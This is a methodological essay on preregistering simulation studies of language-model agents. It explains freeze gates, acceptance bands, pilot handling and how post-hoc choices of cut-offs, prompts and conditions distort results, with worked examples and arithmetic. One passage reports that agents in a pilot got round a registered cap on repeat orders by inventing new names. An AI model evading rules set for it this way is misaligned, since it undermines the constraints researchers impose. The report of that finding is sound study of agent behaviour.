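# Preregistering a simulation study of AI agents: fixing the referee, the constants and the estimators before measuring results

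## What is frozen in a simulation study of AI agents

A simulation study of AI agents places programs that run on language models in an artificial world, such as a market, a game or a workplace, and measures what they do there. Some researchers use the agents as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Others study the agents themselves, because people and companies now let them negotiate, trade and make decisions on their behalf. Preregistering a study means committing publicly, on a stated date, to its hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting its data. To *freeze* a document or a piece of code is to fix it on a stated date, so that any later change must be visible in the record.

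Researchers who simulate AI agents have a lot to freeze before measuring results. They often write the simulated world, the agents' instructions, the scoring code and the statistical analysis themselves, and another run costs them cents.

### A world with twenty agents

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, describes a world small enough to set out here. Twenty agents, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly choose where to sit in a row of 16 positions, which Qian numbers 0 to 15. Each agent's instructions state what the positions pay and where its neighbours sit. The pay has three parts:

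- a reward of g × (12 − |k − 12|) at position k, which climbs from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12 and then falls again
- a bonus γ (gamma) for sitting at position 0, the target
- a dividend of 1 for sitting with one's neighbours

g measures the incentive for agents to move away from the target, and γ measures the incentive to return. With g at 0.7 and γ at 6, the reward is 8.4 at position 12 and 6 at position 0, before any dividend. Qian wanted to know how far the population drifts from the target as these two parameters change.

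A *run* is one complete execution of the simulation with one pair of values for g and γ. It lasts 18 rounds, and only the last twelve count because the first six are a warm-up. Qian combined three values of g with three of γ to make nine conditions, and ran each condition with eight different *seeds*, the numbers that fix the simulation's random draws, for a total of 72 runs. The *mechanics* are the rules of the simulated world, which are written in code and apply whatever the agents do: the payouts, the permitted moves, and what each agent gets to see. A *constant* is any number that stays fixed for the whole study, such as the number of positions (16), the dividend (1), or a cut-off that the analysis will apply later.

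The *referee* turns the record of a run into a score or a label. In Qian's world, this can be a few lines of code, since the record is a list of positions and the score is an average distance. In a simulated office where agents write each other emails, the referee might be a second language model that checks the emails for lies. The label then depends heavily on how the researcher words that model's instructions.

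The *estimand* is the quantity the study is meant to measure, here how strongly drift responds to the levers g and γ. The theory under test predicts that drift is proportional to V × g / γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. The *estimator* is the exact calculation that turns scores into an estimate of the estimand. Qian's estimator takes the logarithms of the condition averages and fits two exponents to them, which the theory predicts will be +1 for g and −1 for γ. Two honest researchers could agree on the estimand and still report different numbers because one averaged over all 18 rounds and the other over the last 12.

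Finally, a *verdict rule* maps the estimates to a conclusion. Qian froze an *acceptance band* for each exponent, the range of results that would confirm the prediction (0.6 to 1.4 for g, −1.4 to −0.6 for γ). The theory applies only while the agents stay spread out, so Qian also required at least six of the nine conditions to have a variance of at least 5.31 and pass some other checks. Otherwise the verdict would be "cannot answer". No condition qualified, because the highest variance in any of the 72 runs was 4.85. If the rule had allowed only "pass" and "fail", Qian would have been under pressure to report the theory as refuted, even though the agents were never spread out enough for it to apply.

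Fixing the seed guarantees less with language models than in ordinary simulations. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, explain that the seed lets others reproduce the same random numbers and helps with finding bugs, and that with enough repetitions it should have a negligible effect on the results. But *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of agents in asset markets, cites OpenAI's description of seeded output as only "(mostly) deterministic". Running the model on one's own machine helps but does not make its output fully reproducible. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that a local model under greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next word, was reproducible at 99.5 percent for its actions and 97.3 percent for its scores; batching and rounding in the hardware account for the rest. Qian stored every reply,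 so that anyone can repeat the analysis without calling the model again. The seed also mattered to Qian's results, because it determined where the population ended up when the two levers had about equal influence.

### Confirmatory and exploratory work

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives the standard reason for committing in advance, which is that it separates *confirmatory* research, which tests hypotheses stated beforehand, from *exploratory* research, which finds hypotheses in the data. Both are legitimate, but a researcher who finds a pattern in the data and reports it as a prediction misleads readers, who will think the idea passed a test it could have failed.

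In Qian's study, the population switched to the target once the bonus γ exceeded the peak reward 12g, rather than responding smoothly to the levers. This may be the most interesting result of the population experiment, but no frozen band covered it, so it is exploratory, and somebody would have to predict it and run the test again.

In practice, the confirmatory side is often a plain table. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a study of language models playing a new strategy game, lists each question with an expectation and a status of confirmed, not confirmed or refuted. One expectation was that one type of language-model agent would beat a player that moves at random, and that the other type would be indistinguishable from it. The random player beat all four agents. The expectation stayed in the table next to the result, so readers can see how wrong it was.

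The start of data collection is harder to identify in a simulation than in a laboratory. Siepe and colleagues point out that it is often unclear, because a researcher building a simulation runs it repeatedly to check whether it works.

### From drug trials to simulations

Medicine adopted preregistration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychology and neighbouring fields followed later, in response to the replication crisis. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat a large set of psychology experiments. As Vaccaro recounts, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did, with effects about half the original size. A leading suspected cause was the flexible choices researchers had made after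 seeing their data. Registering a plan is now fairly common in these fields, through sites such as AsPredicted and OSF Registries, which has over 100,000 public registrations.

Statisticians who test methods by simulation were slower to adopt preregistration, even though they advise other researchers on how to run experiments. The developers of the main template for simulation studies acknowledge this in an interview with the Center for Open Science, which has added their template to OSF Registries.

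### ADEMP and its template

That template is based on ADEMP, a scheme that Morris, White and Crowther introduced in 2019. The name stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. A statistical simulation study evaluates a method of analysis. The researcher generates artificial data with a property chosen in advance, applies the method, and checks how well it recovers that property.

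In an example from Siepe and colleagues, the aim is to compare ways of analysing an experiment that measures people before and after a treatment. The data-generating mechanism draws scores for 50 treated and 50 untreated people from a normal distribution. The true treatment effect is 0, 0.2 or 0.5, and the correlation between the two measurements is 0, 0.5 or 0.7, which gives nine conditions. The main target is the hypothesis that treatment makes no difference, and the estimand is the size of the effect. The methods are three regressions. The performance measures are how often each method finds an effect where none exists, how often it finds one that does exist, and how far its estimates lie from the truth on average.

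The number of repetitions also follows from a stated target for precision. A rejection rate p estimated from n repetitions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. Siepe and colleagues wanted a standard error no larger than 0.005, which requires 0.25 / 0.005² = 10,000 repetitions per condition. A review of 100 articles with simulation studies in three psychology journals found that only 8 percent justified the number of repetitions. In 20 percent, the reviewers could not find a clear statement of what the study was estimating.

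*ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies* (2024), by the same team, is a preregistration form with questions and sample answers for each letter of ADEMP. The questions cover which related simulations the contributors have already run, which values each factor will take and why, what formula defines each performance measure, and what happens when a method returns no result. An optional question covers how large a difference has to be before it counts. Most preregistration forms concentrate on data analysis, but this one also gives considerable weight to the study's design because researchers have so much freedom there and can easily adjust the data-generating mechanism until a favourite method wins.

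### What a template for AI agents adds

ADEMP-PreReg has no field for which language model took part or what its instructions said. General preregistration forms have the same gap. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experiment with coordination games, used one form for both its human and its language-model participants. The sample sizes (100 people in each of three treatments and 50 responses per question from each model) fit the form well enough, but the plan to vary the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, went under "anything else". One of the predictions also contradicts itself, presumably because of a mistyped numeral. It has the same change in instructions both raising and not raising a measure, so any result would have confirmed half of the prediction.

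Vaccaro's template, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, has fields for the model, the prompts and the run settings. Researchers give the exact model version instead of a family name like "GPT-4". If the model runs on a provider's servers, they also give the date of access, since the provider may change the model's behaviour without changing its name. If the weights are downloadable, they give the file's fingerprint. They copy every prompt word for word, because small changes in formatting can shift behaviour. They also state the temperature and other sampling settings, the limits on length and time, and how many times a failed call is retried.

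They also state beforehand how they will handle refusals and malformed replies. Results can differ considerably depending on whether these are dropped, asked for again, replaced with a filled-in value, or counted as a separate category. Vaccaro's wider list of adjustable choices also includes parsing rules, which determine how the code extracts a move from a paragraph of text. These rules belong in the same part of the plan. If a language model acts as referee, the plan also includes its version and prompt.

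The template has one field with no close parallel in most older forms. It covers the history of the *pilot*, the small trial with real agents that precedes the study. Researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether any early result shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro writes that someone who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one has done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because the researcher may have picked the prompt that happened to produce the expected pattern. At the end of the form, researchers declare that data collection has not begun. The template is a proposal, and Vaccaro's paper does not test whether studies that use it are more reliable than studies that do not.

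### Known rules, unknown behaviour

ADEMP carries over to agent studies only in part, as a comparison of the two worked examples makes plain.

| | Before-and-after example, Siepe and colleagues | Twenty-agent world, Qian |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Compare ways of analysing a treatment | Test a law about how a population responds to two levers |
| Data-generating mechanism | Random draws with a chosen effect | Payout code plus 20 language-model agents |
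| Estimand | Treatment effect, which the researchers set themselves | Response of the drift to g and γ, unknown beforehand |
| Methods | Three regressions | One fit on logarithms |
| Performance measures | Distance from the known truth | No direct counterpart; the bands judge the theory |

In the statistical study, the researchers write the right answer into the code and test whether a method finds it. In the agent study, they write only half of the mechanism. They know exactly what position 12 pays, but not how a language model will respond to it.

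That half is still very useful, because the researcher can work out its consequences and write down predictions before calling a model. The peak reward 12g is 3, 8.4 or 24 for Qian's three values of g, and the bonus γ is 2, 6 or 18. Leaving the dividend aside, position 0 therefore pays best in three of the nine conditions. In those three, the whole population settled on position 0 in all eight seeds, as a researcher could have predicted.

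The variance floor of 5.31 was set in a similar way, at a quarter of the variance of agents spread evenly over 16 positions, which is (16² − 1)/12 = 21.25. Freezing the quarter is especially important because it is a judgement and doesn't follow from the size of the world, as the 21.25 does. Qian also noticed that neighbouring positions can differ in reward by less than the dividend for sitting together, so a crowd may stay a position or two away from the best one, and recorded this in the plan as a known distortion.

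Researchers cannot use such a calculation to predict whether agents will respond to the payouts at all, or how often their replies will be unusable. *Legal Is Not Good* studied a game whose rules were completely known. It predicted a wide range of 10 to 50 percent invalid moves for the agents that answered in free form, but the actual figure was 98 percent.

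## How choices made after seeing results distort a simulation

A researcher who sees the results before settling the threshold, the prompt or the statistic can mislead readers in two ways. They can *fit noise* by choosing a threshold, a batch of seeds or a statistic because chance favoured the claim there. They can also *pick favourable conditions* by moving the constants or the prompt to a setting where the effect is real, when it holds only in a narrow range of settings, and leaving the other settings out of the report.

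In Qian's twenty-agent world, a researcher could fit noise by computing the average drift both with and without the warm-up rounds and reporting whichever figure was closer to the prediction. They could also pick favourable conditions by reporting only the three cases in which the target has the highest payoff and claiming that agents generally return to the target. Agents always did so in those three cases, so nothing in the reported data would look wrong.

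Running the simulation again with fresh seeds can reveal whether a surprising result came from fitting choices to random noise, but not whether it came from choosing conditions that favour it.

### A cut-off chosen afterwards

An invented example, with percentages calculated for this report, shows how much a tuned cut-off can matter. Suppose a researcher compares two conditions, A and B, with 20 runs in each. Every run ends with a continuous score and counts as a success if that score is above a cut-off. The researcher doesn't know that the two conditions differ only in name. How often will their success rates differ by at least 40 percentage points in either direction?

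If the researcher fixes the cut-off beforehand at the true median of the scores, each run has an even chance of success. A gap of at least 40 points means that one condition has at least eight more successes than the other. A's successes plus B's failures behave like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses, and the gap is that large when the number is 12 or fewer, or 28 or more. This happens about 1.7 percent of the time, and less often if the cut-off is fixed anywhere else.

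Now suppose the researcher looks at the scores first and puts the cut-off wherever the gap is largest. Statisticians know this largest gap as the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, give the exact formula for its distribution, which Gnedenko and Korolyuk published in 1952. For 20 runs per condition and a gap of eight runs, the formula comes to

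2 × C(40,12) / C(40,20) = 2 × 5,586,853,480 / 137,846,528,820 ≈ 8.1 percent

where C(40,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 items out of 40. (The full formula subtracts one more term, which is too small to change the result.)

This result comes from treating the 40 scores, ordered from lowest to highest, as a walk that steps up for every A and down for every B. The walk starts and ends at zero. Because the agents are identical, all C(40,20) possible orders are equally likely. The height of the walk at any point is the number of A runs minus the number of B runs below that point, so some cut-off gives a gap of 40 points exactly when the walk reaches +8 or −8. If every step after a walk first reaches +8 is reversed, the walk ends at +16 instead of zero. A walk that ends at +16 has 28 steps up and 12 down, so C(40,12) walks reach +8. Including the walks that reach −8 doubles the count.

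The researcher has therefore made a false finding almost five times as likely by moving one number. The increase isn't larger because neighbouring cut-offs sort nearly all the runs the same way, so the 39 possible cut-offs give far fewer than 39 separate chances of a false finding.

If the researcher keeps the chosen cut-off and collects another 20 runs per condition with fresh seeds, the advantage from tuning it disappears. When the conditions do not really differ, the chance of another gap of at least 40 points in the same direction is at most 0.8 percent. When they do differ, tuning the cut-off tends to exaggerate the difference, and a rerun will usually shrink the gap without removing it.

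If tries are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in k tries is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 23 percent for five tries, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. This formula applies to a researcher who keeps running new batches of seeds until one gives a positive result, since separate batches are independent. Trying several statistics on the same runs usually raises the chance by less, because the statistics tend to be correlated.

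### An effect that survives every rerun

Suppose the researcher tries ten values of a payoff constant and reports only the most favourable one. At that value, runs succeed 80 percent of the time in A and 20 percent in B, while at the other nine the success rates are identical. If a sceptic reruns the code at the reported value, with 20 fresh runs per condition, a gap of at least 40 points in the same direction will appear about 96 percent of the time. The finding will therefore almost certainly be confirmed, but the average gap over all ten values is only 6 points, and knowing that would change how readers judge a claim that A beats B.

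One experiment by Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, could have produced both distortions. They rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs and each choose one of two letters, M or Q. Agents earn 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch, and over time the population settles on one letter. They wrote a baseline and seven variants that each changed one detail, and ran every version with 20 seeds.

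| Change to the baseline | Populations settling on M, out of 20 | Rounds until 95 percent of choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 16.1 |
| Past moves told as a narrative | 9 | 15.6 |
| Past moves in JSON, a data format | 6 | 17.6 |
| Oldest moves listed first | 9 | 19.9 |
| Score counted cumulatively | 7 | 14.9 |
| Perfect matching instead of random pairs | 11 | 19.4 |
| Random letter after an unreadable reply, without asking again | 7 | 15.3 |
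| Model answers as a player instead of an outside observer | 20 | 5.3 |

The first seven rows range from 6 to 11. Downes and colleagues treat the whole range as noise, and new seeds would probably put the rows in a different order. Two identical versions can differ by 25 points about 15 percent of the time, and seven versions make 21 pairs. But someone who compared only the JSON version with the perfect-matching version could report their 25-point difference and think up a reason for it.

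In the last row, by contrast, all 20 populations settled on M, almost three times as fast as in any other version. New seeds would very likely give the same result, but that result depends on a single instruction. The original simulation asked the model to predict a player's move as an outside observer. A researcher building a similar game could easily write "you are a player" instead, find that every population settles on M, and never learn that the other wording gives something close to a coin toss. Downes and colleagues used a different model and different settings from the original study, so their result shows how sensitive their own version is and does not refute the original.

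*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 played ten rounds. They cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when their persona was written in a plain format and 23.0 percent when the same persona was written in a descriptive format. Across 30 pairs of runs with matched seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Depending on the format they chose, researchers could report that GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperates or that it mostly betrays, and either result would replicate.

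The choice of model can also be a favourable condition. Across the persona formats that Ye and colleagues tried, the largest difference in cooperation was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Switching from the plain to the descriptive format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against simple programmed opponents, compared with 75 when two language-model agents played each other. A researcher who tests a prompt on a single agent may badly underestimate its effect in a population, although for DeepSeek the effect was smaller when agents played each other.

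Most formatting changes have a much smaller effect than this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that changing what the agents are told altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changing how the same information is presented altered it in only 8 of 71. But listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 points in one model, Qwen3-14B. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), one combined change to the wording and position of text in the prompt raised cooperation from 0 out of 40 to 37 out of 40. I doubt anyone could guess beforehand which formatting choices are harmless.

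Finding the best settings once and keeping them does not solve the problem either. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines simulated survey respondents, including those of a highly cited earlier study. Some plausible configurations reproduced the human pattern of answers fairly well, while others matched it poorly or produced nothing usable. A configuration that did well on one feature of the human data generally had no advantage on the others.

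### An invented method that wins

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) deliberately picked favourable conditions to show how easily this can be done. Their study concerns statistical methods, not AI agents. They invented a prediction method called AINET by modifying the elastic net, an established form of regression that shrinks the weights of its predictors to avoid overfitting. In AINET, how much each weight shrinks depends on how important a different method, a random forest, rates that predictor. The three statisticians had no reason to expect any improvement from this change, although it sounds sensible.

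They first registered a protocol that specified 128 scenarios with 2,000 repetitions each, four competing methods, and the Brier score as the main performance measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Under this protocol, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression.

They then began to cheat, first by changing the process that generated the data so that only a few predictors mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression in some conditions, but the elastic net was still about as good, so they removed it from the comparison. A researcher could defend this by saying that the three remaining competitors covered the range of methods well enough. Finally, they reported only the scenarios with few events per predictor, where AINET looked best.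 A researcher could defend that by saying that journals want short papers. These changes made AINET appear to improve on well-established methods, although it had no expected benefit.

Pawel and colleagues also list practices that fit noise, such as trying random seeds until the favoured method wins, and they warn against switching the performance measure after seeing the results. Their demonstration produced a misleading result without doing either. Its thousands of repetitions left little noise to fit, so fresh random numbers would probably have reproduced the result. A reviewer might have asked why the elastic net was missing, but only the protocol shows that it had been in the comparison and that the data had originally come from a different process.

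Most researchers who make such choices after seeing results do not intend to deceive anyone. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research* (Siepe, 2025) quotes the statistician Brad Efron, who remarked in 2001 that it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples". Efron added that people put less effort into tuning the old method than the new one. In an agent study, a researcher might similarly rewrite the prompt for the condition of interest a dozen times and leave the prompt for the comparison condition unchanged.

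### Cheap and flexible

Vaccaro measured how far such choices can move a result in a language-model experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency of people to let an arbitrary number they have just seen influence their estimate of something else. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher could defend.

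For each specification, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls estimates towards itself. Typical values for people are 0.3 to 0.6. The language models' values ranged from clearly negative, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.0. By choosing among the specifications, a researcher could report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. The researcher could also pick three models from different companies that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check.

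Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring. The range also mixes the two distortions. Some extreme values may be noise that would disappear on a rerun, and others may be stable effects of a particular model and question. Rerunning every specification with fresh samples would separate them.

Vaccaro's explanation for why agent studies are especially exposed rests on two things, the cost of another attempt and the number of defensible choices:

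- Experiments with people leave researchers many choices, but each new attempt means recruiting and paying participants, getting ethical approval and waiting for data.
- Conventional machine-learning benchmarks cost little to rerun, but the test questions and the scoring are fixed, which leaves less to adjust.
- Experiments with AI agents cost seconds and cents per attempt, and the researcher can change the model, the prompt, the settings, the parsing and the outcome measure.

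Vaccaro argues this qualitatively and does not measure how often researchers search through specifications. But the scale of the experiments already described makes the argument plausible. Downes and colleagues ran eight versions of a society of 24 agents, 20 times each, with about 32,000 model calls. Running all eight versions with people would require 3,840 participants. Some researchers instead conclude from the low cost of such experiments that preregistering them is pointless.

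Readers of a study on one model also cannot tell whether its author tried two others first, and the published code reproduces only the version the author kept. Vaccaro therefore considers the evidence much stronger when a study commits to three models and reports all three than when it tests six and reports the three that worked, even though the two papers might look the same.

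## Dividing the study into phases with a freeze gate between them

Researchers can't plan a simulation completely before running it. Some bugs appear only when the code runs, and researchers can't tell whether a language model will interpret a payoff table correctly until they try it. But a trial run may also show them where their hypothesis is likely to succeed. A phased plan therefore lets them look at some things early and makes them wait for others. A *freeze gate* separates each phase from the next. Researchers state in advance which items they must freeze and which checks must pass before they can continue.

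### Six phases

| Phase | What researchers may look at | What they may still change | What must be true before they go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the world | Rules, code, calculations by hand | Everything | The code pays agents, and informs them, as the written rules specify |
| 2. Test with scripted agents | Every record and score | Everything | The referee scores known behaviour correctly, and the analysis can reach every possible verdict on made-up data |
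| 3. Pilot with real agents | Share of readable replies, understanding of the rules, response to each lever on its own | Prompts, reply format, length of runs, remaining constants | The agents meet thresholds that the researchers wrote down before the pilot |
| 4. Freeze | Nothing new | Only slips that a final check turns up | Plan, prompts, code and verdict rule carry a date |
| 5. Run | Crashes, costs, counts of unreadable replies | Nothing, except by an amendment recorded before the runs it governs | All planned runs have finished, or a stopping rule fixed in advance has ended them |
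| 6. Apply the verdict rule | Everything | Nothing in the planned analysis; any further analysis is exploratory | The frozen code has produced a verdict |

The first two phases need no secrecy, because no AI agent has acted yet. A *scripted agent* is a simple program that stands in for an AI agent, such as one that moves at random or always takes the position with the highest payoff. Researchers know what it will do, so they can use it to check whether the scoring code is right.

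The pilot is harder to handle because it has to show how real agents behave without revealing whether the hypothesis holds. It is still necessary, because agents do things that no calculation from the rules would suggest. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), an experiment on how agents choose what to measure when measurements are noisy, had registered a cap on repeat orders. In trial runs the agents got round the cap by proposing new names, most of them not viable, and the team withdrew it before the main run.

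It also helps if somebody other than the lead analyst reads the pilot. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, built a text adventure in which one language model plays, another narrates, and the game's code records whether the quest can be completed. After a small pilot, the lead analyst, who had read only part of the record, reported that the control condition was clean. A separate session of the language model Fable 5 then checked every turn and found that the narrator drifted towards describing a depleted budget in the control condition too. The project repaired its detector before the main games began.

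Researchers can write the freeze gate into the code that starts the main run. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested how invented biographies in the prompt change the programs that two models write. Their script would not start collecting responses until it had confirmed that the plan was signed, that the models matched the registered ones, and that the tasks had passed a difficulty check. Nobody read the responses during collection. The team added these locks after two failures in earlier versions of the project, an unauthorised run on six models and a biased dry run.

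A study can also continue after its verdict if the continuation has its own freeze. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes a program that regulates the simulated emotions of agents, locked a plan on 10 June 2026, and the combined results were examined the next day. On 20 June it registered an extension to a fourth model family, Grok 4.3, which reused the earlier transcripts unchanged. The choice of Grok was not blind, because the first results were already known, but the new data could not change the existing verdict.

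### Who has seen what

A freeze gate works by keeping information about outcomes from the people who set the thresholds, which matters much more than how many documents they sign.

Suppose a researcher pilots conditions A and B, sees that A wins when a payoff is 6 but not when it is 2, and then freezes a thorough plan with the payoff at 6. Fresh seeds won't reveal that the payoff was set after seeing the comparison, since A's advantage at 6 is real. The pilot should therefore hide the comparison between A and B, or the researcher should report having seen it.

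Someone working alone can't really hide a file from themselves, but they can write the pilot script to print only the share of readable replies and the response to each lever. They can also debug on a different model, as Qian did with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, whose results never counted towards a verdict.

By the same reasoning, a plan dated after the runs began can still be sound. Bronder drafted the decision rules for one series while its games were already running, but before reading any of them. If readers accept that nobody had looked, the rules could not have been fitted to the results. For the next series, Bronder committed the rules 18 seconds before launch, and the run's log records which version of the code it used.

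*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to avoid relying on the researcher's word. Researchers register the study and a rule for deciding which new model qualifies before the provider releases the model they will test. No one can have seen that model's outputs at registration, and choices tuned to an old model may not carry over to the new one. This protects less against a prompt wording that favours the hypothesis on every model, since researchers could find that wording by testing existing models.

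### Qian's capability gate

Qian's preregistered study, a single-author preprint from July 2026, is a good case to follow through the phases. It contains two experiments.

In one of the two experiments, agents bet on the result of three fair coin tosses. The result is the state of the world, so there are eight possible states. Each agent sees part of the result, perhaps through an unreliable sensor, and assigns a probability to every state. The agents bet against each other in those proportions, and the winners split the pool. The theory predicts that the difference between two agents' wealth growth rates equals the difference in how much information they have. Both agents face the same pool odds, so the odds cancel when we subtract one growth rate from the other. Qian measures information in nats, and seeing one fair coin toss is worth ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The other experiment is the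 row of 16 positions from the first section, with its incentive g and bonus γ.

Qian published the parts of the study in this order:

1. the plan for a *capability gate*, a cheap test of whether the agents respond at all, with one small amendment before any gate run
2. the results of the gate
3. the main plan, with six predictions, their acceptance bands, a budget and the verdict rule, before any run of either experiment
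4. a second amendment, and then the code that runs the experiments and applies the bands, tested on mock data
5. a third amendment, after a faulty first pass of the betting experiment and before the repeat
6. the results of the betting experiment, and then those of the population experiment with the overall verdict

The gate existed because two earlier attempts at the population experiment had failed on a small 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one of them, the agents stayed randomly scattered under all nine conditions, apparently unable to read the payoffs. For the gate, Qian ran 12 agents for 8 rounds with one lever switched off, using four seeds each time, and separately checked whether agents could use a private signal.

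| Check | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus only (γ = 18, g = 0) | Mean position at most 5.5 | 0.0 in all four seeds |
| Incentive only (γ = 0, g = 0.7) | Mean position at least 9.5 | 12 to 13 in all four seeds |
| Each agent sees one coin toss | At least 0.347 nats extracted | 0.693 in all three agents |

Agents placed at random on positions 0 to 15 average 7.5, so each lever had to move the population's average at least two positions away from 7.5. The information threshold is half a bit, which is half the information in a fair coin toss. The small model would have failed the gate. The gate cost $8.76 of the study's $138.76 total.

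Qian writes that passing the gate "says nothing about the predictions". For the population experiment, this is true of the predicted exponents. When g is zero, the predicted drift V × g / γ is zero, which has no logarithm, and when γ is zero, the formula divides by zero, so none of the gate runs could enter the fit. A population that followed the law and one that jumped abruptly from one end to the other would both have passed the gate.

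The betting experiment is less clear-cut. If agents report exactly the probabilities implied by their signals, the predicted equality holds algebraically. The gate had already shown that they do so on average when each sees a different coin. It was still unknown how they would handle overlapping and noisy signals.

The gate runs also showed a sign of trouble that the thresholds did not check for. A mean position of 0.0 is possible only if every agent sits on position 0, which leaves none of the spread that the theory requires. Qian froze the required spread after these runs. Someone looking for a confirmation could have set it low enough to be met, but Qian evidently did not, since no condition reached it. A further check with both levers on, printing only the variance, might have revealed the problem for a few dollars, or might have missed it, depending on which condition it used.

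Qian froze the main plan before writing all of the code, then found two inconsistencies in the plan while writing the code, which led to the second amendment. The gate also didn't cover the live betting market, where only 36 percent of the bets in the first pass were readable. Testing the finished code with scripted agents and then piloting every part of the instrument would probably have caught these faults before the freeze.

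### Five gates for a study not yet done

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, sets out a more detailed plan, which nobody has yet carried out. It grew out of an attempt to predict how badly agents coordinate from a single index, stake × (1 + information deficit) / (1 + alignment). In a companion study, which trained agents by reinforcement learning to share resources, the index predicted worse than a model with a separate effect for each ingredient. Most of the repairs in that study were exploratory, so Farzulla proposes five gates for a future confirmatory one:

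- *Treatment delivery*: before training any agents, generate a large sample of conditions and check that they have the intended properties, within a stated tolerance.
- *Mechanical benchmarking*: work out which results the rules force, whatever the agents learn.
- *Estimand registration*: choose one primary outcome, and list the alternatives as secondary.
- *Model competition*: compare the favoured formula with simpler and more flexible ones on data that none of them has been fitted to.
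- *Scope and multiplicity*: state which settings the claim covers and which comparisons count as one family when correcting for multiple tests.

The delivery check is needed because agents may not receive the condition the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher wants four agents with completely opposed goals, meaning a correlation of −1 between every pair. If n quantities each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance n + n(n − 1)ρ. A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which for four agents is −1/3. A condition labelled "full opposition" would therefore not have the intended correlations. In a language-model study, the equivalent check is to read the finished prompts. Qian gave every agent its own random relabelling of the positions, to cancel out any preference for particular numbers, and a mistake in the relabelling could attach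 the bonus to the wrong position.

Mechanical benchmarking guards against mistaking a change in scale for a change in behavior. If a researcher multiplies all rewards by a number called "stake", the losses grow by the same factor even when the agents behave as before, so larger losses alone don't show that higher stakes worsen coordination.

Of the five, only treatment delivery has an explicit failure condition. Mechanical benchmarking also belongs before the freeze, and could lead the researcher to redesign the world. Estimand registration and scope are part of the frozen plan. The competition between models happens after the run, but the researcher has to list the competitors beforehand. A team adopting the plan would need to add rules for what happens when a check fails.

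### Rules that choose the next step

A pilot often shows that something needs adjusting, and a researcher who can adjust it freely could pick the change that favors a preferred result. Vaccaro's template lets researchers set staged rules, which fix before the pilot which results will lead to which changes. The idea comes from registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the data exist. For example, researchers could commit to lengthening the context by 500 tokens if agents get fewer than 20 percent of the pilot tasks right, and to switching to harder tasks from a backup set if they get more than 90 percent right.

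Such a rule leaves no free choice only if it is complete. With 30 pilot tasks and a true accuracy of 20 percent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 7 percentage points, so a researcher who can add tasks at will can often move the measured accuracy past the threshold. The rule should therefore fix the size of the pilot, as well as the number of adjustments allowed before the team gives up. It should also use the accuracy from the baseline condition or from all conditions pooled, since a rule that depends on the gap between conditions would require someone to look at that gap.

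Salomon and colleagues hit the ceiling described in Vaccaro's example. Without any invented biography, Claude Opus passed 92 percent of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 97 percent. Before the run, the researchers amended the plan to remove correctness as a main outcome, and they acknowledged that the study could not have detected an improvement. It could still detect harm, and correctness on Opus fell to 67 percent when the biography described a librarian. A staged rule with a backup set of harder tasks might have let the study test for both improvement and harm.

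Researchers can apply the same idea to whole stages of a project. The protocol of *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning study, stated in advance what to conclude from each possible outcome and prohibited lowering thresholds or adding seeds afterwards. The study failed all three gates in its first stage, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

### When a gate earns its place

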